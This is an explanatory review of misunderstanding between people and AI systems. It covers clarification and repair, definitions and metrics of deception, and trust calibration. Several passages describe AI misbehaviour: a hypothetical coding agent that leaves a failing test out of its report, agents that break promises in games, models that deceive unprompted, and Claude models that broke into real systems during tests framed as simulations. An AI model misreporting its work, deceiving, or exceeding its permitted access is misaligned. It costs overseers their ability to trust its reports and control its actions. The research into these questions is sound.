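The results for disgust show that judges can agree and still be wrong. The first four judges agreed more on disgust than on any other emotion and were fairly confident, but they mostly took it for happiness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the avatars didn't reproduce the expression properly. The judges saw only the avatars, not the original videos, so the experiment can't show at which step the disgust was lost.

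Two other faults are easier to locate. The tracking software can misread the eyes of users who wear glasses or have small eyes, making the avatar blink or squint constantly. The recordings avoided this problem because the actors' faces were easy to track. Better tracking could fix the blinking, but it would not fix the second fault, which is that the pig's face looks sad at rest and tended to make viewers feel sad whatever emotion it was showing.

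### When a person controls the avatar

People who appear as avatars in video meetings encounter similar errors, but they know what their own faces are doing. *Perception in Pixels* (Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry, 2025) studied 32 people in eight groups of friends or colleagues. Each group solved map puzzles over FaceTime, once with ordinary video and once with Apple's Memoji, cartoon heads that copy the user's expressions.

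When their faces were at rest, one participant saw her avatar frown and another saw his smile. The first said, "I had to put up a smile so it'd translate onto the screen". A third couldn't always tell whether a partner was thinking or the Memoji wasn't reacting, and a fourth found that people had to say aloud that they were still thinking.

The woman with the frowning avatar could correct it because the screen showed her own avatar next to the others. She saw that it was frowning when she didn't intend to, and changed her face until it showed the expression she wanted. But she had to smile to make the avatar look neutral, and several participants said they focused a lot on their own avatars at first.

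Participants were still more satisfied with the collaboration when they used avatars (4.13 out of 5) than when they used ordinary video (3.66). Many liked not having to worry about how they looked. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether people read one another correctly. The participants already knew one another, so misread expressions may have done less harm than they would between strangers. The study dates from 2023, and newer avatars may track faces better.

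### Does an agent know what its face is showing?

In the virtual-child system, ChatGPT receives a transcript of the trainee's words and produces text. Salehi and colleagues describe no way for it to receive information about which emotion Audio2Face detected or how the face looked. If the child gives an angry reply but looks sad, and the trainee says, "You seem sad", ChatGPT has no record of the expression that prompted the remark. Speaking as the child, it might deny being sad, or accept the description and continue as a sad child. The video-meeting participants had real faces to compare with their avatars, but for an agent the nearest equivalent is the emotion in its instructions or its text.

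None of the three avatar studies tested an agent that received feedback about its own face. The simplest feedback would be Audio2Face's settings, sent back to the language model as text. The model could then detect that the software had turned anger into sadness, but not that the face looks sad at rest. It could detect that from a picture of the finished face if it read faces as people do. It might not, since Qwen3-Omni's ratings of how sarcastic a synthetic voice sounded were essentially unrelated to people's.

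The method behind legible movement could also be used to choose an avatar's expression. Software could estimate how likely viewers are to see the intended emotion in each expression and choose the one with the highest probability, rather than checking whether the face matches a label. The estimates could come from ratings like those for Amelia and Emory, which would have shown the designers that Emory's angry face doesn't work without sound. For robots, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* similarly proposes basing the model of what observers expect on demonstrations and feedback from people. Such data may have to come from the particular people who will use the machine, since five people each expected HERB to reach in a different way.

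## Do people and agents notice a misunderstanding and repair it?

People often misunderstand one another and usually sort it out within a turn or two. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Repair also happens in conversations with AI systems, but the person does most of it.

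### How people catch a misunderstanding

An *acknowledgment*, such as "I see", tells the speaker to go on. A *clarification request* checks a point before it causes a misunderstanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) quotes an English lesson in which a pupil describes being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A *correction* comes after a misunderstanding has become apparent. In a recorded conversation that Abbaschian discusses, a mother asks Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television. Claire thinks she means the oven alarm, and the mother corrects her in the next turn.

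The mother could do this because Claire's response showed what she had understood. An acknowledgment shows much less, because someone who has misunderstood can also say "OK". In fog at Tenerife in 1977, the captain of an aircraft radioed that it was "now at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff roll. The controller thought the aircraft was waiting at the takeoff position. They continued the exchange without clearing this up, and the aircraft hit another on the runway, killing 583 people.

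Abbaschian distinguishes the size of a misunderstanding from how easily people and agents can notice and correct it. A large misunderstanding often makes something obviously odd happen, while a small one can leave the conversation looking normal, so people keep acting on it. This is a good reason to expect unnoticed misunderstandings to do more harm, but there is little systematic evidence that they do. Researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding because somebody corrected it, so they tend to miss the ones nobody noticed.

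### Do people correct a machine as readily as a person?

In 2016, Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie of the London School of Economics (LSE) published an experiment on this question, described in LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*. A chatbot called Cleverbot produced all the replies participants received. Half the participants typed to it in a chat window, and half spoke across a table to a person who repeated Cleverbot's replies from an earpiece. Within each half, some participants knew the words came from a chatbot and others believed they came from a person.

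In one study, people tried to repair misunderstandings less often when they believed they were addressing a machine. Cleverbot wrote the replies in every condition, so people probably had as much to correct but were less willing to make the effort. Accounts of the study disagree about the effect of the human body. LSE says it made no difference, while Abbaschian reports that people also started fewer repairs in the text window.

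Users of language models nevertheless correct them often. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares conversations with OpenAI's models from two services, WildChat and Bing Chat, with those in MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant.

| Type of turn | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User corrects the assistant | 18% of user turns | 3% |
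| User rephrases a request | 5% of user turns | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% of user turns | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% of assistant turns | 2% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% of assistant turns | 5% |

These figures don't contradict Corti and Gillespie. Their experiment kept the same chatbot and varied what people believed about it, whereas the figures from the logs also depend on how often each assistant made mistakes. The tasks also differed between the collections, and a language model labelled the turns.

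Some users give up on correcting the model and try again in a new session. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour. Problems also tended to continue, as users signalled a problem in 12% of first turns but in 30% of turns that followed such a signal. One failure may lead to another, or some requests may be hard to get right.

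### How often do language models ask?

Shaikh and colleagues report that models are three times less likely to clarify than people, but this compares models with their own users. People who played the assistant clarified no more often than the models did, so the figures don't show that a person in the same role would have clarified more. The evidence is more convincing for follow-up questions, which ask for more information about something already understood. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the models but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants, so people in the assistant role also asked far more than the models.

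The 2023 study compares people and models in the same role. GPT-3.5 was given real conversations up to a certain point and wrote the next turn for a teacher, a person offering emotional support or someone asking for donations. Its turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain an acknowledgment, a clarification request or a follow-up question. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns, and the model in 0.6%. In the lesson about the class leader, the model wrote "That's great to hear!" where the teacher had asked about a head girl. But it asked nearly as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

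Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to preference training, which may favour direct answers over questions, just as it favours plain statements over expressions of doubt. Their results for one pair of Mistral models are mixed. In emotional-support conversations, the model with preference training asked follow-up questions in 16% of turns, compared with 20% for the model without it, but it acknowledged and clarified somewhat more often.

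To test whether models ask questions when they should, the 2025 study introduced RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. Some are too vague to answer well, such as "I need to remove a heart". Seven models answered without asking a question in 96% of cases where none was needed, but they asked the appropriate kind of question in only 2% of cases where one was needed. The labels for which requests needed a question are rough, because they come from a program that predicts from the request alone how the user will continue. This program does only moderately better than chance, although the researchers kept only its most confident correct predictions. When a similar program decided when to tell a small Llama model to ask, the model's overall score rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for models without this help.

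A model that doesn't ask for clarification may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when asked to answer, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages.

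This resembles how the role-playing models could state what a character had heard but didn't write accordingly. But the models may not have known which questions were ambiguous, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the real cases without understanding what makes them ambiguous. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

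The models in these studies are old by current standards. The newest are o3-mini and GPT-4.1. Newer models can ask many questions in some settings. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) studies mismatches between a robot's plan and a person's goals. With one prompt, Mistral-Small-24B asked an average of six questions, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma-4-26B two. These averages don't show whether the questions were useful.

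### A message passed through two assistants

Abbaschian's taxonomy, published in August 2026, combines research from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering. It opens with an invented example in which a head of state wants to write to a defence ministry, and both sides use AI assistants.

| Step | What happens | The failure, according to Abbaschian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The head of state instructs an assistant | The instruction doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare or act | An underspecified intention |
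| The assistant writes the letter | It adopts the more consequential reading without mentioning the choice | An inference from different background assumptions |
| The ministry's assistant reads the letter | It treats a query as an order | A mistake about what kind of act the message performs |
| The minister reads a summary | The minister takes the lack of hedging as urgency, though it comes from summarising | An overestimate of what both sides share |

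Each failure is ordinary, but nobody gets a chance at any step to ask, "Do you mean prepare, or act?" By the end, the first assistant's guess looks like an instruction from the head of state.

Abbaschian sorts the eleven mechanisms in the taxonomy by function. Eight create a misunderstanding. Two mainly make an existing one worse: a medium that removes cues such as tone of voice, and the habit of blaming a person's character for an unclear message. The last, repair failure, determines whether anyone discovers the problem.

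A misunderstanding counts as material when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where M is the meaning the speaker intended, M̂ is the meaning the listener reconstructed, d is the distance between them, and τ is the point at which the listener would act, commit or conclude differently. Whether anyone detects it is a separate matter. A party can notice a misunderstanding only if something in the conversation makes one seem more probable. In the date-parser exchange, "Great, merge it" has no such effect, because the developer would write it whether or not they knew about the skipped test. If the chance of a misunderstanding was 10% before the reply, by Bayes' rule it is still 10% afterwards.

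Abbaschian argues that assistants that summarise remove cues that guard against misunderstanding, and those that relay messages remove the chance to repair it. Clearer writing could therefore reduce misunderstandings while people catch a smaller share of those that remain. A survey of user satisfaction might reflect only the drop in misunderstandings.

The taxonomy describes cases but gives no data on how often each mechanism occurs. Its author alone coded the nine illustrative cases, six of which are constructed or stylised. The mechanisms can also be hard to tell apart. Abbaschian defines an intention as underspecified when the speaker hasn't settled on a meaning. But in the opening example, the head of state leaves out the distinction because it seems obvious, which fits an overestimate of shared knowledge better.

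### Why agents make repair harder

Claire's mother could correct her within seconds, but when a coding agent misreads a request, the mistake can affect many files before anyone can object.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) identifies twelve communication problems with agents. Five concern what the agent has to convey to the user, three concern what the user has to convey to the agent, and four apply in both directions. One of those four is verification. An agent can misunderstand or ignore a goal even when the user states it clearly, so both sides need a way to check. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a software bug may miss the requirement that the fix work with older versions, forget to update the tests, or remove an unrelated feature.

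Checking for misunderstandings is harder because an agent may take different steps each time it receives the same request. The model's output varies, and the agent's actions change the environment. A user who saw the agent respect a constraint yesterday therefore can't be sure it has done so today. Agents can also spend money or overwrite family photos, and a correction may come too late to undo the damage, so Bansal and colleagues want users and agents to find misconceptions before the agent does anything irreversible.

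### When is it worth asking?

Questions take time, and too many are irritating. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support turns when prompted to do more grounding, while people did so in 28% of theirs.

İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue in *Dialogue is the Plan* that ambiguity can be useful. People leave things vague to save effort, which works as long as they have enough common ground and can easily repair misunderstandings. An agent that tried to settle every detail in advance wouldn't save that effort. But İnan and colleagues want an agent to ask rather than guess once its uncertainty about the other party's intentions passes a threshold.

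The two positions are compatible if the threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. A simple rule is to ask when

p × [n × R + (1 − n) × U] > Q

where p is the probability that the agent has misread the request, n is the probability that the user notices the resulting mistake, R is the cost of repairing a noticed mistake, U is the cost of an unnoticed one, and Q is the cost of a question that settles the matter. Suppose that p is 10%, a repair takes 10 minutes, an unnoticed mistake eventually costs 300, and a question takes 3.

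| Chance that the user notices | Expected cost of not asking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0 minutes | Go ahead |
| 95% | 2.5 minutes | Go ahead |
| 90% | 3.9 minutes | Ask |
| 50% | 15.5 minutes | Ask |

The numbers are invented, but in this example going ahead quickly becomes harder to justify when users overlook mistakes. Asking is also a weaker option if the developer is away and the agent has to wait an hour for an answer.

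A threshold also doesn't help when the agent's estimate of p is too low. In the main example from İnan and colleagues, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM, and the other replies "Confirmed", although they are in different time zones. Neither registers any uncertainty, so neither would ask. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test how well agents could estimate their own uncertainty. A fixed rule, such as always repeating a time with its time zone, would catch this error without an estimate of p.

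Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, tested partners that never ask or answer anything. In their game, a person and an agent each had half of the rules for sorting objects into bins. Sending a message used up a move, just as placing an object did. Thirty people played three games with each of four versions of the agent, without knowing which version they had.

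| Measure | Agent that asked and told | Silent agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Moves per game | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| Rejected placements by the agent, per game | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Messages from the person, per game | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The silent agent did about as well because it could guess. The game rejected impossible or wrong placements, so a bad guess wasted little more than a move. Going ahead without asking makes most sense when mistakes are caught this way. The developer's software, by contrast, gave no sign that a test was missing.

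People sent the silent agent as many messages as the one that replied. Peng and colleagues see this as a persistent demand for communication. People may have sent some of the messages to find out whether this agent would answer, since the versions changed between games. Participants found the silent agent the most confusing of the four versions. When asked whether it had told them anything useful, they often treated its moves as messages.

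## When do people call such a gap deception, and what does it do to trust?

A developer who finds the skipped test a week after the release will probably ask whether the agent lied. The answer depends partly on what counts as deception. Some definitions require an intention to mislead, while others require only that someone end up with a false belief.

### Intentions and effects

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) adapts a definition of deception from psychology that requires an intention. Under its version, a language model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

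Most accounts of lying, which is narrower than deception, also refer to the speaker's state of mind. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three features that philosophers and linguists often treat as central: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. It describes a 1981 experiment in which the speaker's belief was the best predictor of whether people called something a lie, and whether the statement was false was the worst. When a speaker said something true while believing it was false and intending to deceive, 70% of participants still called it a lie.

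A traditional definition of deception, "to cause to believe what is false", is based only on the effect. Critics object that it counts every honest mistake as deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a narrower definition that also leaves out intention: a misrepresentation of the truth that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The paper omits intention because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It borrows this approach from the study of animal behaviour, where the same problem arises.

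People also disagree about whether an omission can be a lie. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that an explanation could count as a lie by omission if it is short only because it relies on the listener's false beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a lie has to be said, but *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, argues that silence can be a lie when everyone knows the rules for speaking up. In its example puzzle, children must step forward once they know that their own forehead is muddy, so a child who knows but stays put misleads the others.

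### The omitted test

Suppose the agent runs a command to "show" the developer the test output, which includes a failure. The command and its output are both in the agent's context, so the developer seems to have seen the failure already, and the agent leaves it out of its final message, which says only "The parser accepts the new format." But the developer saw only a collapsed line, and concludes that all 42 tests pass.

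| Definition | What decides the case | Is it deception? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief the model considers false | The agent treated the failure as something the developer already knew | No |
| Causing someone to believe what is false | The developer wrongly believes that every test passes | Yes, if leaving a false belief in place counts as causing it |
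| A misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does | The developer merges the code, but the message contains no false sentence | Only if an omission can misrepresent |
| Silence where a known rule requires a statement | Both parties know that reports must name every failing or skipped test | Yes, if there is such a rule |

Suppose the developer had written, "I can't see test output from here." If the report and the developer's false belief were the same as before, a definition based on effects would classify the case the same way. But the omission would be harder to explain as a perspective error, and a definition based on intention might now count it as deception.

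The last row of the table suggests a practical way to avoid the dispute. A team can require every report to list the skipped tests and treat any omission as a fault, regardless of what the agent thought the developer knew.

### Working out what the agent took to be true

Without such a rule, whether the gap counts as deception depends on what the agent "believed" about the developer. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. An agent that thought the developer already knew about the failure should mention it readily when the developer asks whether any tests were skipped, while one that was concealing it would be more likely to evade the question.

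A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. If someone asks a copy of an agent, "Why did you hide the failure?", the copy may answer as if it had hidden something, even if the original agent hid nothing.

An agent's reasoning trace doesn't settle whether it was deceiving anyone. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents made public promises in games and often broke them when they gained by it. A language model scored 20,428 of these broken promises for how aware the agent seemed of deviating, from 1 (no awareness) to 5 (strategic awareness). For most models, most cases scored at the low end. The paper calls them all lies, but few would qualify under a definition that requires a deliberate attempt to deceive. But a trace can leave out what determined the agent's choice,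 so the low scores don't show that the agents had lost track of their promises.

A model's statements can also make its behaviour look more innocent than it was. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests whose instructions described a simulation. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It also regretted relying only on the models' statements to infer their beliefs. It found no attempt at concealment, so the models were accused of recklessness rather than deception.

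### Measuring how far the listener was misled

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, avoid the question of intention by measuring the listener's beliefs. In their dialogues, one language model knows the facts and another has to find them out. For example, a seller who wants a buyer to view a house knows whether it is big, has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and is in a quiet neighbourhood. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes. The researchers then calculate

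Belief misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

Here φ is the list of facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, b₀ is the listener's beliefs before the speaker's first message, bₙ is their beliefs after the last of n messages, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the differences between beliefs and facts. The score is how much further from the truth the listener has moved per message, so a positive score means the listener was misled. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts out wrong about two facts and is right about everything after three updates, so the score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67.

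Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely each measure tracked their ratings.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
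| Deception count | The share of messages that a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | The share of messages that a language model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A language model's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best, but the difference between them is too small to be reliable with only 60 dialogues. Deceptive regret doesn't depend on what is true, so people may have been responding partly to how much the speaker changed the listener's mind.

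Belief misalignment can detect misleading messages that contain no false statements. In one generated conversation, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent replies that the display is "vibrant, responsive" and "feels intuitive". The customer ends up with false beliefs about the screen, the weight and the battery, although the deception count for the conversation is zero.

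By this measure, a lie can also improve someone's beliefs, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. If a small house has many bedrooms and the seller calls it big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. They kept the facts in their tasks independent of one another to avoid such cases.

### Why the measure can overstate deception

Abdulhai and colleagues warn that belief misalignment can overstate deception if the listener misreads the speaker or reads too much into a minor cue, and can understate it if the listener is sceptical. They think their own results avoid this problem because their simulated listener is rational.

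One of the paper's own examples casts doubt on that. A charity worker avoids discussing the charity's weaknesses, and the donor's false beliefs rise from two to four, giving a score of 0.25. The paper attributes this to the worker's omissions, such as not saying that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. But according to the record of the donor's beliefs, the donor was already wrong about that at the start. The two new false beliefs are that the charity has high administrative costs and that it isn't planning a community kitchen in Kenya, though the worker had mentioned the kitchen in nearly every message. The increase seems to come more from a faulty estimate of the donor's beliefs than from anything the charity worker did.

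Some results for the house task are just as odd. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 out of 1 when prompted to be honest and 0.47 when prompted to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model may have overcorrected, but poor estimates of the buyer's beliefs could also explain the pattern. GPT-4o mini's scores were in the expected order, at 0.30 with the honest prompt and 0.39 with the lying one. Until someone explains these results, it is hard to interpret the paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns without being prompted to.

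Applying the formula to work reports raises two more problems:

- **Good news can cancel out bad.** Suppose the developer starts out 50% sure that the parser accepts the new format (true) and 50% sure that all the tests pass (false). After the report, they are certain of both. Their total distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 before the report and 0 + 1 = 1 after it, so the score is zero. Scoring each fact separately would reveal that the developer was misled about the tests.
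- **The standard is the truth, not the agent's records.** An agent that pushed its work to the wrong place and sincerely reported "Done" would score as deceptive, although it had only passed on its own mistake. In the house task this can't happen, because the seller's instructions contain the facts.

### Comparing easy and hard questions

Wu and colleagues look for signs of intention in the pattern of a model's answers. They gave 16 models logic puzzles with invented names. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and states rules, such as that if Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Cara, then Ann can contact Cara. The model must say whether one person can reach another through a long chain. In the same conversation, it also answers an easier question about a related, shorter chain.

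The *deceptive behaviour score* is the probability that the model gets the hard question wrong and the easy one right:

δ = P(hard answer wrong and easy answer right)

Wu and colleagues treat the model's answer to the easy question as its belief and its answer to the hard question as what it chooses to express. They take this idea from research on people, who are more likely to reveal what they believe when a question takes little mental effort.

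The *deceptive intention score* compares puzzles of equal difficulty whose correct answers differ:

ρ = log [P(right when the answer is yes) / P(right when the answer is no)]

A model that is right 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 45% of the time when it is no scores log 2, or about 0.69. A model with no preference scores 0. The researchers also ask every question in a logically reversed form and average the results to cancel out any bias toward the word "yes".

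For most models, both scores rose together as the puzzles got harder, and larger models did not always score lower. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone is enough. A high δ may only mean that the model can't solve the hard puzzles and is guessing. A high ρ may come from a systematic hallucination, in which case the model doesn't "know" that its answer is false. They regard high values of both as strong evidence of deception.

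However, an honest model with no hidden aim could also score high on both. If a model loses track of long chains and tends to assume that a connection exists, it will answer the short questions correctly and get the long ones wrong mainly when the answer is no. It would also do worse as the chains got longer, as most of the 16 models did.

The coding agent, too, may have left the failed test out of its report without any plan to mislead, even if a copy of it correctly answers a direct question about the test. Similarly, the role-playing models broke boundaries that they could state.

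### Do people think a robot can lie?

Ordinary users seem willing to call a machine a liar. In Kneer's experiment, 333 people in the United States read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in her office. In the other she has just gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement happens to be true.

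| Share who said that Ken lied | Human | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| The statement was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row wasn't statistically reliable. In every version, at least about three-quarters of participants thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, and they blamed the robot as much as the human. When the statement was accidentally true, fewer than 20% thought Ken had actually deceived anyone, yet most still called it a lie. That version would show no belief misalignment, because the guest ends up believing the truth.

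Kneer concludes that intention matters more to people than success. Participants in Kneer's study read what Ken thought, whereas those in the dialogue study read a conversation between a seller and a buyer and had to infer the seller's intention. A badly misled buyer may have been one of their clues. This could explain why the effect on the listener tracked their ratings well, without contradicting Kneer's conclusion.

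For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how people would judge the coding agent. The story describes a robot that "can take its own decision" and states what it knows and thinks. A developer who discovers the skipped test isn't told what the agent thought they knew. The story is also about a deliberate false statement, not an omission.

Kneer worries that if people blame the machine, they may put too little blame on those who use it to deceive, and he reports finding this in other experiments. Fenoglio's view that only people can answer for an assertion would do little to prevent this if the public doesn't share it.

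### Robots that hide or feign abilities

A machine can also mislead people about itself. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three short stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband, who died three years ago, will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video during a guest's stay. In the third, a robot helping to carry a couch says it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything.

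| Measure | Lies about the husband | Hides its recording | Feigns soreness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Approval, from −100 to 100 | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Thought that nobody except the robot was deceptive | 79% | 20% | 75% |

People found the lie and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned soreness. People can therefore call something deceptive without condemning it. Many justified the lie as a way of sparing the woman pain. Most participants who read about the recording also held a person responsible, usually the owner or manager of the house.

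Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the ratings may reflect the details of the story as much as the kind of deception. For example, filming a guest invades their privacy, and people might object to it almost as strongly if the robot did nothing to hide the filming. Only 60–72% of participants, depending on the story, explicitly identified the behaviour that the researchers meant them to judge.

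The feigned soreness resembles the perception gaps that a robot's face can create. Pepper's eyes, for example, suggest a much wider field of view than its camera has, even if nobody designed them to mislead. Researchers disagree about whether such cues are deceptive, but people in the study were no more likely to answer "not sure" about the soreness than about the lie or the recording.

Correcting people's beliefs may not remove the effect of such cues. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which people respond emotionally to a machine even though they know it is a machine. Someone might know that the robot can't feel sore and still want to put the couch down, and measuring only false beliefs would not detect this as deception.

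### How much trust is the right amount?

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that the aim should be appropriate trust rather than simply more trust. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, while people who trust it too little miss help they could have used. This extends the idea of calibrated confidence from single answers to trust in a whole system.

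Trust should also vary with the task. A developer might reasonably accept an agent's statement that it edited a file, which is easy to check, but want to see the test output before believing that all the tests pass. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in more than a third of work reports, so accepting every report unread would be too trusting. But many of the reports described real and useful work, so refusing to use agents because of that figure could also be a mistake.

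A perception gap that nobody notices does not lower trust. The developer who believes that all 42 tests passed thinks the agent has succeeded again, and may check its next report less carefully. People learn from experience how far to trust a system, so a misleading report can lead them to trust it more than they should.

### Feeling understood

People can also misjudge how well a system understands them. In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) call people's sense that a system understands them *perceived shared understanding*. They asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in part of a real conversation, either successful or unsuccessful, and describe how they and the AI seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently.

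The answers fell into eight themes. Five appeared in descriptions of both similar and different understanding: whether each side understood the other's words, they shared goals and approaches, the conversation flowed, the result was satisfactory, and the AI grasped the context. The other three appeared only in descriptions of different understanding: the AI's lack of human-like abilities, its technical limits, and the user's suspicion of its answers.

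Most of these can be present even when a perception gap is large. The date-parser exchange flowed well, both sides apparently wanted the same thing, and the developer was satisfied with the result, so the developer would probably have reported a high level of shared understanding. Liang and Banks argue that the perception of shared understanding is likely to matter more socially than whether the AI really understands. For overseeing an agent's work, whether the AI really understands has to matter more.

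Suspicion isn't a reliable guide either. One participant became suspicious because ChatGPT listed account books they had never heard of, and accepted only the familiar ones. That was a sensible way to avoid possible inventions, but it would also rule out correct information that was new to them. A wrong answer that fits what the user already believes might arouse no suspicion. The study collected people's descriptions and didn't check whether ChatGPT had been right, so it can't show how often suspicion was justified.

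### Does a suspected lie do more damage than an honest error?

People lose trust after they discover an error. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people avoided an AI's advice after seeing it make a mistake. In the experiment the article reports, participants gave less weight to a chatbot's advice when its explanation suggested the advice might be poor, so they were responding at least partly to the quality of the advice. Avoiding a system after one mistake is a cruder reaction, and it leaves people worse off if the system is still better than the alternative.

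Neither finding compares an honest error with a suspected lie. Kneer measured blame, and Rosero and colleagues measured approval and deceptiveness, but neither measured trust. Rosero and colleagues mention a prediction from the ethics literature that users who discover a robot's hidden abilities may feel "betrayed", and that this may permanently damage the relationship. Their experiment didn't test this prediction because participants read about someone else's robot and never found out that a robot had misled them.

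There is still reason to expect a suspected lie to affect trust differently from an honest error. Lee and See distinguished trust based on a system's performance from trust based on its purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do. An honest error mainly affects trust based on performance. If an agent pushes a branch to the wrong repository, the developer has a reason to check the next push, but little reason to doubt what the agent reported about its tests. A suspected lie also raises doubts about the agent's purpose, and so about every earlier report in which it might have had something to hide, including those the developer can no longer check.

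This argument is about how people ought to respond, and actual users may not draw that distinction. They also have to decide which kind of case they face, and the message looks the same in both. Many users in Yang and colleagues' collection were dissatisfied when they challenged false claims, but that doesn't show whether they suspected the agent of lying.

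## How can the gap be measured?

Most experiments on this subject compare only two things, such as a log with a report or a model's confidence with a reader's. Researchers need four quantities to distinguish a system that was wrong from one that was misunderstood, and to tell whether the system expected the misunderstanding.

### Four quantities, three differences

Take any statement about an agent's work, such as "every test passes". Four numbers from 0 to 1 describe where it stands after an exchange:

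- F, the fact, is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.
- S is what the system's records or probabilities represent. It is 0 or 1 where the execution log settles the matter, and the model's confidence where it doesn't.
- P is the system's prediction of how sure the user will be.
- U is how sure the user is.

Three differences follow:

System error = S − F

Perception gap = U − S

Perspective error = U − P

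The last of these covers only the system's perspective error. A user's mistake about what the system knows would need a fifth number.

In this invented example, after the agent sends its report on the date parser, someone asks the developer and a copy of the agent to respond to four statements.

| Statement | F | S | P | U | System error | Perception gap | Perspective error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
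| Every test passes | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| The fix is on the release branch | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| The parser can read every customer's files | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The old date format still works | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

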